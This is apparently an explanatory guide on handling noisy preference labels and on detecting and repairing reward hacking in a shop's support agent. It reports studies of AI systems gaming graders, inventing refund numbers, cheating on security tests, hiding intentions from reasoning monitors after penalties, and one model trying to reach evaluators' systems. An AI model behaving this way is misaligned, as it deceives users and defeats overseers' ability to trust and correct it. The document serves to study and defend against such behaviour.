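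2. Given those rates, recalculate the probability of each right answer for every item.

Both approaches fail when raters make the same errors. Suppose Ana and Ben see only the agent's final reply and always give the same verdict, which is right 80% of the time. Carl is now a specialist who checks the payment record and is right 90% of the time. He agrees with each of them on 74% of tickets, so the formula estimates Ana's and Ben's accuracy at 100% and Carl's at 74%. The shop would then give the most weight to the reviewers with the least evidence. Testing all three reviewers on tickets with known answers would reveal the mistake.

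### Training on comparisons that may be wrong

When reviewers compare two attempts, the usual model of their choice is the one given earlier, which makes the better attempt more likely to win as the difference in value grows. It is called the Bradley-Terry model and dates from 1952. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain how developers fit a reward model to such choices. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to reduce this loss:

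loss = −ln σ(score of the preferred attempt − score of the other), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Suppose a shop's reward model scores a curt reply that correctly issues a refund 2 points above a charming reply that fails to. Each reviewer's vote for the curt reply adds 0.13 to the training loss, and each vote for the charming one adds 2.13. If the shop keeps every vote and 80% favour the curt reply, the loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 points. If it keeps only the majority choice, the dissenting votes no longer limit the gap, and training can keep widening it.

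A soft label keeps this information by using the share of votes, q, as the target:

loss = −q ln σ(gap) − (1 − q) ln σ(−gap)

For a 3–2 vote, the best gap is 0.41. A 5–0 vote has no finite best gap, so it helps to add one imaginary vote to each side. The best gaps are then 0.29 for a 3–2 vote and 1.79 for a 5–0 vote.

A different correction applies if some labels are simply wrong. Suppose reviewers press the wrong button, or misread which attempt is which, with a known probability ε. The probability that a label favours A is then:

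P(label favours A) = (1 − ε)σ(gap) + ε(1 − σ(gap))

Training minimises the negative log probability of each reviewer's label. If 80% of labels favour A and the label error rate ε is 10%, the share of reviewers who really prefer A is (0.8 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 87.5%, and the score gap between A and B that minimises the loss rises from 1.39 without the correction to 1.95 with it. The correction also limits the effect of any single label, which can add at most −ln 0.1 = 2.3 to the loss.

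The shop should apply this correction only to mistakes. If the 20% who chose B actually preferred it, the correction would wrongly shrink their share to 12.5%. The shop also needs the right error rate for each type of ticket. If reviewers mislabel 5% of ordinary comparisons and 40% of those about split payments, an average rate would be wrong for both.

Huang and colleagues' method, RGPO, infers the most probable preference for each comparison, leaves out probable ties, and gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agree. In a test on MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons by 227 people, plain voting produced ties in 12% of comparisons and RGPO in 29%.

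They then trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model:

| Training data | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Plain vote, without the least confident comparisons | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| RGPO without the weights | 37.5% | 45.4% |
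| Full RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain came from the better labels. One reason may be that the weights are mild. With λ = 1 in the formula and equally reliable raters, a 3–2 vote still counts 58% as much as a unanimous one.

With a Qwen model, however, RGPO lowered the Arena-Hard score from 78.2% to 77.1%. AI judges scored both tests, so the results don't show that people would prefer the trained models. Huang and colleagues also found that most of the very low reliability scores belonged to people who had labelled only a few items, so a low score may simply reflect too little data.

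### What a noise estimate of 48% measures

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) filters out suspicious labels instead of correcting the loss. The method compares each label with the reward model's predictions for similar answers and leaves out the labels that fit worst, up to the estimated share of wrong labels.

In the main test of the filter, 20% of the labels were flipped at random. On HelpSteer, a set of answers scored for helpfulness, the reward model's mean squared error was 0.083 with ordinary training, 0.080 with a standard loss correction and 0.063 with the filter. This is good evidence that filtering can remove random flips. It doesn't show how filtering would treat a sincere minority opinion, which would also conflict with the labels of similar answers.

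The paper also estimates the noise in five common datasets:

| Dataset | Original judgments | Share flagged as possible errors |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Ratings of severity | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | Scores from people | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Scores from an AI model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | Choices between two chatbot replies | 39.0% |
| SHP | Choices inferred from votes on Reddit | 47.8% |

Pan and colleagues found that Cleanlab, a program that compares each label with the prediction of a classifier that wasn't trained on it, flagged nearly half of the labels in SHP. A flag means that the classifier and the label disagree. Either could be wrong, or the question might have no single right answer, so the count doesn't show that nearly half of the people behind SHP chose wrongly.

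The two highest figures probably have a simpler explanation. Pan and colleagues score answers one at a time, but HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two answers was preferred. The 321,600 items they list for HH-RLHF are exactly twice the 160,800 comparisons in its training set, which suggests they split each comparison into a "chosen" answer and a "rejected" one. A good answer gets the label "rejected" if the other was even better, and a classifier can't detect this from one answer alone.

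Suppose the quality of answers is spread evenly from 0 to 1, pairs form at random, and people always choose the better answer. A classifier given the exact quality of every answer would still disagree with 25% of these correct labels. If the answers in each pair were similar in quality, the figure would approach 50%. Cleanlab doesn't flag every disagreement, so its estimates needn't match these figures, but they can be large even when people make no errors.

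Low estimates can also mislead. If all the shop's reviewers passed false promises, a classifier trained on their labels would learn to pass them too and flag none. The shop could test such a program by having specialists relabel a random sample of both flagged and unflagged tickets.

### Labels from what users do

Users can also provide labels without answering any questions. Ratings are rare, as *UXBench* (2026) confirmed in a sample of 400,000 chatbot turns, where likes and dislikes were far less common than other signals from users' behaviour. Those other signals are ambiguous:

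| What happens | Likely label | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A customer clicks "this solved my problem" | Success | She believed a false promise |
| A customer asks again in different words | Failure | She left out a detail the first time |
| An employee edits the agent's draft | Failure, with the edit as a better version | The employee prefers a different style |
| A customer leaves the chat | None | She got what she needed, or gave up |

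A missing click is also ambiguous. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats a click or copy as the result of both liking an answer and deciding to act on it. Suppose 80% of customers are satisfied with replies about delivery dates and 80% with replies about refunds, but 40% of the satisfied customers click after a delivery reply and only 10% after a refund reply. If nobody else clicks, the click rates are 32% and 8%, so the refund replies look four times worse. Dividing each rate by the chance that a satisfied customer clicks gives 80% for both. To estimate that chance, the shop would have to ask a random sample of customers whether they were satisfied.

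Written reactions contain more information, but they need interpreting. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), an AI judge read developers' messages to a coding assistant and marked the previous response as good, bad or neutral. It also recorded how confident it was and whether it considered the criticism fair. It was instructed to choose neutral when a message was ambiguous.

In their 2025 study of chatbot conversations, Liu and colleagues measured how hard it is to identify and classify feedback in users' messages. Two people labelling the same messages agreed with a kappa of 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on its exact type, such as a rephrased request or a correction. GPT-4o-mini did much worse when labelling whole conversations. It found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it marked as feedback contained none. Newer models may do better.

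Even correctly identified praise can be a bad training signal. In one of the two datasets, much of the praise came from users thanking the model for giving them harmful content. When Liu and colleagues trained the Vicuna-7B model to imitate praised answers and avoid criticised ones, its score on WildBench, a set of difficult user requests, fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with that dataset and to 24.3 with the other.

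Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that feedback is more useful than such results suggest and that AI judges overlook its benefits. They had models revise faulty answers with and without the user's criticism. On real conversations, the criticism raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. When the large model fixed the problem only with the criticism, an AI judge comparing the two revisions preferred the fixed one 34% of the time.

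An AI model also judged which problems counted as fixed. Its judgments agreed well with people's on artificial errors (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly on real conversations (0.24), so the real-world gains are uncertain. The study tested whether feedback helps repair one answer, which is easier than improving a model's later answers through training. It therefore doesn't change Liu and colleagues' mixed results on training, which were also scored by AI judges.

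Much feedback applies only to the person who gave it. An AI filter classified 47.9% of the criticisms Don-Yehiya and colleagues collected as applicable to everyone who asks the same question. The rest included cases like a user asking for a pasta recipe and then saying it should be vegan. If a shop's customer asks for replies in Spanish, the shop should store that preference with her account rather than train the agent to write to everyone in Spanish.

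Polite customers cause a further problem because they can sound satisfied when they have given up. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small models every night on attempts that simulated users seemed to approve of. One version of the program that read the users' reactions counted polite surrender as success, and three of the five models trained with it collapsed. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of the five models trained with that version stayed close to models trained on true outcomes, but they then declined because few clear verdicts were left to learn from.

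Reading users' reactions correctly wasn't enough when the users lacked the facts. On tau2-bench, where customers can't see the database, 80% of the attempts selected for training were failures in which the customer had thanked the agent. The shop should therefore treat a customer's thanks only as evidence about tone.

### Does filtering delete minority views?

Removing inconsistent raters can change what a model learns. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Removing the same number of raters at random would probably change some verdicts too, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of inconsistency alone.

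The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. The paper's abstract presents this gap as the effect of filtering, but if the groups contributed equally, dropping the less consistent one would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

The gap also doesn't prove that the consistent raters were right. Someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 can't contradict herself by much, so a consistency filter may favour harsh raters. Personal traits such as demographics and ideology explained little of the inconsistency, so the filter is less likely to exclude one social group disproportionately. But it would still remove more lenient verdicts than harsh ones, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it improves reward models.

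In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue against choosing a single winning reply per prompt. They asked 20 people in Malaysia which of three AI replies to each prompt were acceptable, with three people judging each prompt. On 85 of 107 prompts (79%), at least two replies had majority support, so picking one winner would discard another acceptable reply. Their example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

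The 79% figure is weaker evidence of cultural differences than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all replies. If they had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more replies with majority support. The result does show that people often accept several answers. A form that asks them to pick only one would not record this.

Majority voting can also reduce a minority's influence, even without a filter. Suppose 20% of reviewers sincerely prefer replies without an apology. If random panels of five vote on each label, that preference would decide only 6% of the labels. Reliability weights could reduce the minority's influence further, because on a question of taste a method like RGPO can score people as unreliable for disagreeing with the majority.

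Keeping every label can also distort the results. If 30% of labels were random clicks, a real 80–20 preference would appear as 71–29. In a small group of customers, that much noise could hide a strong preference. Removing careless answers can therefore protect minority views, as long as the shop doesn't treat disagreement as evidence of carelessness.

### When to drop, weight, relabel or keep a judgment

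The shop should drop a label only because of how the reviewer produced it, never just because it differs from the others. Repeated tickets, known answers and short explanations usually provide enough evidence to choose:

| What the shop finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| A reviewer fails easy known tickets of every kind | Drop her labels from that period |
| A reviewer changes her answer on repeats, and nothing in the ticket gives a reason to prefer either | Drop the answer or count it as a tie |
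| Reviewers understand the question differently | Rewrite the question and relabel |
| A reviewer is wrong only on one kind of ticket | Have a specialist relabel those tickets |
| Reviewers have the same facts but differ in accuracy | Weight their votes, using known tickets to check the weights |
| Reviewers agree on the facts and hold stable but different views | Keep all the views as a soft label, or as several acceptable answers |

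For the worn shoes, the shop would drop the vote of the reviewer who hadn't read the ticket and count the vote of the reviewer without an opinion as a tie. It would define "resolved" as following the policy and ask the reviewer who had misunderstood it to judge again. A specialist would check whether the shoes had a manufacturing fault. If they didn't, the refusal was correct regardless of the votes. The shop would then only have to decide whether the agent should have apologised. It could ask more reviewers and train on the share who say yes, or a manager could write the answer into the policy.

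## Finding and fixing feedback that the agent has learned to exploit

Even a grader built on careful labels makes some mistakes, and training makes an agent repeat the behavior that those mistakes reward most. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns a high reward without doing what the designers wanted the reward to measure. An agent can do this without planning to. The shop's agent might invent a refund number once by chance, earn a reward of 1, and then do it slightly more often.

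### How a rising reward can hide a decline

When an agent trains for a long time on an imperfect reward, it often gets better at the task and then worse while the reward keeps rising, which is called over-optimisation. Early in training, doing the task better is usually the easiest way to raise the score. Later, improving at the task raises the score less, and tricks that the grader accepts become the easier way to raise it.

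Suppose the shop trains its agent with the cheap grader, which accepts 15% of failed tickets, rejects 10% of resolved ones and accepts 95% of replies with an invented reference number. Training could go like this:

| Stage | Success when working honestly | Tickets with the trick | Average reward | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 0% | 0.750 | 80.0% |
| Early | 86% | 1% | 0.797 | 85.1% |
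| Middle | 88% | 10% | 0.824 | 79.2% |
| Late | 88% | 50% | 0.880 | 44.0% |

The early version of the agent is the best, but the late one has the highest reward. Plesner and colleagues saw the same pattern with the weaker of their AI judges. Wolf and colleagues found that retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons helps.

### From a suspicious score to its cause

The shop can trace such a fault in five steps:

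1. Score every saved version with a measure that never affects training, and look for a reward that rises while this measure stalls or falls.
2. Read transcripts that earned high rewards, starting with those on which the two measures disagree.
3. Pick a suspect trait, such as a phrase or a habit, and compare the scores of similar attempts with and without it.
4. Repair the grader, then confirm that it rejects the old tricks and still accepts honest work.
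5. Test later versions for the same trait, including in situations where the faulty reward never applied.

For the first step, the shop would need about 650 simulated tickets per version to detect the fall from 85.1% to 79.2%, assuming its second refund check makes no errors.

In the second step, reviewers are much more likely to find the trick if they read transcripts that passed the training grader but failed the second check. At the early stage, only 1% of tickets contain the trick, so reviewers who read 30 random tickets that the training grader had accepted would have about a 30% chance of seeing it. Only about 3% of all tickets would pass the first check and fail the second, but nearly a third of those would contain the trick, so reading ten of them would give reviewers a 98% chance.

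An AI monitor can do some of this reading. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), GPT-4o read the work of a more advanced model that was training on coding tasks. The monitor caught far more cheating when it could read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes before it acts) than when it saw only the model's actions. The model found two tricks that worked in nearly all its training environments. In both cases, the cheating rate dropped sharply after the team noticed the trick and fixed the bugs that allowed it.

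### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a search in a released product. ChatGPT's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors, which was mostly harmless.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked its responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" in a few responses asked them to include the word. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

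A bigger rise with GPT-5.4 led to a second analysis. At the time, ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, which users could select for a playful style. It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

This pointed to the training for that personality. With help from its coding agent Codex, OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, though this figure doesn't show how much higher the scores were.

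The comparison also doesn't prove that the word itself raised the score. Playful answers are more likely to contain goblins, and the reward was supposed to favour playful answers. The shop could separate the two explanations by editing replies. Suppose its AI judge gives an average of 0.78 to replies containing "I've personally checked this" and 0.70 to other replies to the same tickets. A program deletes the phrase and the judge rescores the replies. If they still average 0.77, the phrase mostly occurs in replies that are better for other reasons. If the average falls to 0.70, the judge is rewarding the phrase and needs repair.

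OpenAI had applied the reward only when the model was using the Nerdy personality. But as creature words became more common with that personality during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred to responses without the personality. It didn't report a training run without the Nerdy reward, so this conclusion is based on the matching trends rather than a controlled experiment.

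Mentions of goblins also spread through reused data. Developers often use a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate them. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It later identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. However, GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex against mentioning them.

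The shop could have the same problem if it repaired its grader but kept old tickets with invented reference numbers as examples. It should rescore everything in the agent's memory and training data with the repaired grader. Deleting every example that contains a suspicious phrase would be quicker, but it would also remove legitimate replies, such as those that quote a real reference number.

### Measuring how training spreads a trait

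Comparing scores shows whether a reward favours a trait, but not how quickly training will spread it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduces a framework for this called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common, so that developers can act on the cause of a bad trait and not only on the symptom. The paper, which has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tests the framework on several models and training set-ups.

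A formula from evolutionary biology can also track such changes. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average level of a trait, applies to the training of language models too. For a trait that is visible in the output, the change from one update is:

change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s)

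Here s is the amount of the trait in a reply, for instance 1 if the phrase is present and 0 if it isn't. The weight ω is the reply's probability after the update divided by its probability before. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if replies with the trait tend to gain probability.

Suppose 10% of the agent's replies contain "I've personally checked this", and an update makes those replies 1.2 times as likely on average. The covariance is 0.10 × 1.2 − 0.10 = 0.02, so the share rises to 12%. If each update raised the phrase's odds by the same factor, about 46% of replies would contain it after ten updates.

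A trait can spread even if it earns no reward itself, as long as it tends to occur in replies that training favours for other reasons. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. A trait can spread this way only if some replies already contain it, so it helps to look for traits while they are still rare.

They tested the formula on a model with half a billion parameters, using multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a hint that another person had suggested one of the four answers. Training rewarded only correct answers, whether or not they matched the hint. When at least half of the training hints were correct, the trained models followed almost every wrong hint in the test. The formula's estimates closely matched the measured change.

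The fault in this experiment was in the training tasks, where following the hint earned reward too often. The reward itself was sound, so repairing the grader would not have helped. The shop could make the same mistake if every simulated customer was right about the order, because the agent might learn to stop checking. It would have to add customers who are mistaken.

The shop can use the formula only if it has access to the probability of each reply under both versions. The formula also measures a change but not its cause, so the shop would still need the score comparison to find out which grader was responsible.

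### Repairing a grader and penalising tricks

Fixing an exploited reward sometimes requires changing what the grader compares. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to question other models and uncover hidden bad behaviour. They first tried two rewards that scored each investigation separately. One depended on how concerning the findings were, and the other was a pass-or-fail score on models with a planted behaviour. The auditor learned to exploit both, by manufacturing alarming findings or by announcing conclusions it hadn't established.

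Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model in the same scenario. They also made half of the training cases harmless, which was necessary to keep false alarms rare. The auditor scored 72.7 for quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. The shop could similarly add simulated tickets on which the refund call always fails, so that a confident promise never deserves a reward.

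Designers can also leave the grader unchanged and subtract points whenever a monitor detects cheating. This is simpler, but it penalises only the cheating that the monitor catches. Suppose the grader gives every false promise a reward of 1, and the shop changes this to −1 if the monitor catches it. If the monitor catches 90% of plain false promises but only 20% of vaguely worded ones, the plain ones earn −0.8 on average and the vague ones earn +0.6. If an honest report of a failed refund earns 0.4, training would favour vague false promises over honest reports.

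In its 2025 experiment, OpenAI reduced the reward whenever a monitor flagged a model's reasoning. With this penalty, the model solved more tasks honestly and cheated less, but the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating because the model no longer wrote down what it intended to do. The monitor could read only the model's reasoning, and would probably have caught more if it had also seen the actions.

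Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, raises the same concern about current systems. According to the introduction to his lectures, he argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) that models sometimes respond to penalties by cheating more cleverly, and that no available fix is dependable yet.

An experimental alternative called GRAFT lets the model learn the trick in a part that developers can remove (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*). When a monitor detects cheating, the update changes only a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, which the developer deletes after training. In tests, this could also prevent tricks the monitor had missed, while the model still learned the intended task. Hu and colleagues used only small models and simple monitors, so the shop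 would have to test the method before relying on it.

### What to keep out of the reward

A measure can reveal over-optimisation only while the agent isn't being trained to optimise it. This applies to the second refund check, the random audits and the agent's written reasoning. The reasoning is especially valuable because the agent may state a plan there that its actions don't reveal. OpenAI therefore recommended in 2025 that developers avoid putting strong training pressure on an agent's reasoning.

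OpenAI later broke this rule by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (CoT stands for chain of thought) examines what happened. During part of the training of several recent models, AI graders could read the models' reasoning in the attempts they scored. OpenAI discovered this only when it built a system to search past training runs for such mistakes. Anthropic had made a similar error, which exposed the reasoning in 8% of training episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

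OpenAI argued that the damage was probably small. Access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and a measure of how well monitors could read the models' reasoning stayed about the same. OpenAI also repeated GPT-5.4 Instant's training without the mistake and got the same result, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about releasing the models. The rest of his concern was about rare effects. Suppose a model mentioned a goal such as gaining power in 0.1% of the attempts that the faulty grader scored, and the grader marked down only those. The grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts, so it would penalize 15 attempts in a million (the review gives ten times this number, apparently by mistake). The model might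 still learn to leave such goals out of its reasoning, and the average scores would hardly change.

OpenAI's tests couldn't rule this out. A grader that saw the reasoning and one that didn't agreed about as often as two graders that didn't see it and had slightly different prompts, but this comparison could easily miss a 1% disagreement. The total amount of training is also secret and may be so large that even a tiny share of it has an effect. The reviewer personally estimated a roughly 3% chance that the models had learned to hide misaligned goals or other worrying thoughts.

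Keeping reasoning away from graders doesn't protect it completely. The review notes that rewarding a model's outputs can also change its reasoning, and that a new model can inherit an older model's habits by training on its outputs. These effects may be larger than the accident's, and they are harder to remove.

The shop's easiest protection is software that removes the agent's reasoning from every transcript before it reaches the training judge. A second program should check what the judge received, since OpenAI's written policy didn't prevent the mistake. A separate monitor can still read the reasoning and alert a person, who then repairs the faulty task or grader. Even this somewhat favors tricks the monitor misses, because those are the ones that survive repeated repairs.

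### When an agent adapts to its grader

The reward hacks described so far may just be habits that happened to be rewarded. An agent could also learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. Researchers at Apollo and OpenAI call this reward-seeking. In one example, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained what looked like stray data from a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

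Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, measured this by training two copies of a model on invented documents, such as articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents implied that the grader preferred one coding style and the developer's leadership preferred another. For the second copy, they implied the reverse. The measure is:

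grader gap = use of a style when the grader prefers it − use of the same style when the grader prefers the other

If the first copy used the style in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 40 percentage points. Because another authority always wants the opposite, a large gap means that the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues tested the method on a model that Redwood had trained to exploit rewards. Its gap for one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

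They then applied the method to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities, without safety training. The gap tended to grow as training went on, while gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. In two honesty tests, a late-stage model kept a promise or reported results truthfully far more often when the documents had implied that the grader rewarded honesty. The documents made little difference at an early stage. These results don't show how the released o3 would behave, because it also had safety training.

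An agent like this could weaken the first step of the shop's procedure by recognising the simulated copy as a test and behaving well only there. The second refund check would then look fine while the agent's handling of live tickets got worse. The shop should also run that check on live tickets and make simulated customers write like real ones.

### How often agents cheat in tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how often current models break the rules of a test. Each model had to find a hidden piece of text by solving security puzzles within set limits. CyberScoop's *AI models keep getting caught cheating* quotes the definition of cheating, which covers any action outside the task's scope or against its rules that serves as a shortcut to the goal. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports the rates, based on 475 runs per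 model:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The margin of error is two to three percentage points if the runs are independent, and larger if many runs repeat the same puzzle. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is therefore probably real, but the differences among the three GPT models could be due to chance. The rates are higher than most that CAISI found in its own tests, partly because CAISI counted only successful cheating. Neither set of figures measures how often a support agent would cheat, since a hacking test encourages an agent to look for ways around obstacles.

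AISI found no link between a model's capability and its cheating rate. It suspects that the rate depends on how developers train and align each model, but the published rates aren't enough to test this.

When AISI asked the models about their cheating afterwards, the models said it was wrong less than half of the time. They often hadn't mentioned it in their reasoning either. A team that only questioned its agent, or only read its reasoning, would miss part of the problem. AISI says no model has yet got cheating past the manual review behind its published results, though it couldn't know about cases the reviewers missed.

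The most serious incident happened on a test that AISI had set up wrongly, making it impossible to solve. One model used an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. AISI found no damage, but said the attempt could have worked if its systems had been less secure. Cheating was also the only way to pass the faulty tests in Vaid's experiments. The shop should remove impossible tickets from training, because only attempts that exploit a fault earn a reward on them.

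### Whether live users expose cheating

The goblin case partly supports the view of Jackson and colleagues that live users will object to cheating. User complaints led to the first word count, and users also noticed the bigger rise with GPT-5.4. But they noticed the habit, not its cause. The Nerdy personality was removed about four months after the first count, and by then the next model had already started training on contaminated data. Cursor caught Composer's needless questions through its own monitoring.

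Customers are less likely to expose a trick they can't see. Suppose the shop's agent quotes an invented reference number on 1% of tickets, or 100 a week. At the rates assumed earlier, 60 of those customers would write again within a week, compared with 16 if the agent had handled their tickets normally. The 44 extra contacts would be hard to notice, because the usual weekly total of 1,600 typically varies by about 37 by chance. A random review of 300 full records would have a 95% chance of including at least one of these tickets.

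The 60 complaints would still be useful if somebody read them, because many would include a reference number that doesn't exist. The shop could have a program group repeat contacts by subject each week and send any new cluster to a reviewer. A complaint can also reveal a trait nobody had thought to measure, as when ChatGPT's users objected to its overfamiliar tone.

Some tricks will produce no complaints. A customer has no reason to object to a refund for worn shoes, or to flattery they enjoy. If the agent learned to refund everyone who sounded angry, customer ratings would go up, repeat contacts would go down, and the problem would first show up in the shop's accounts.
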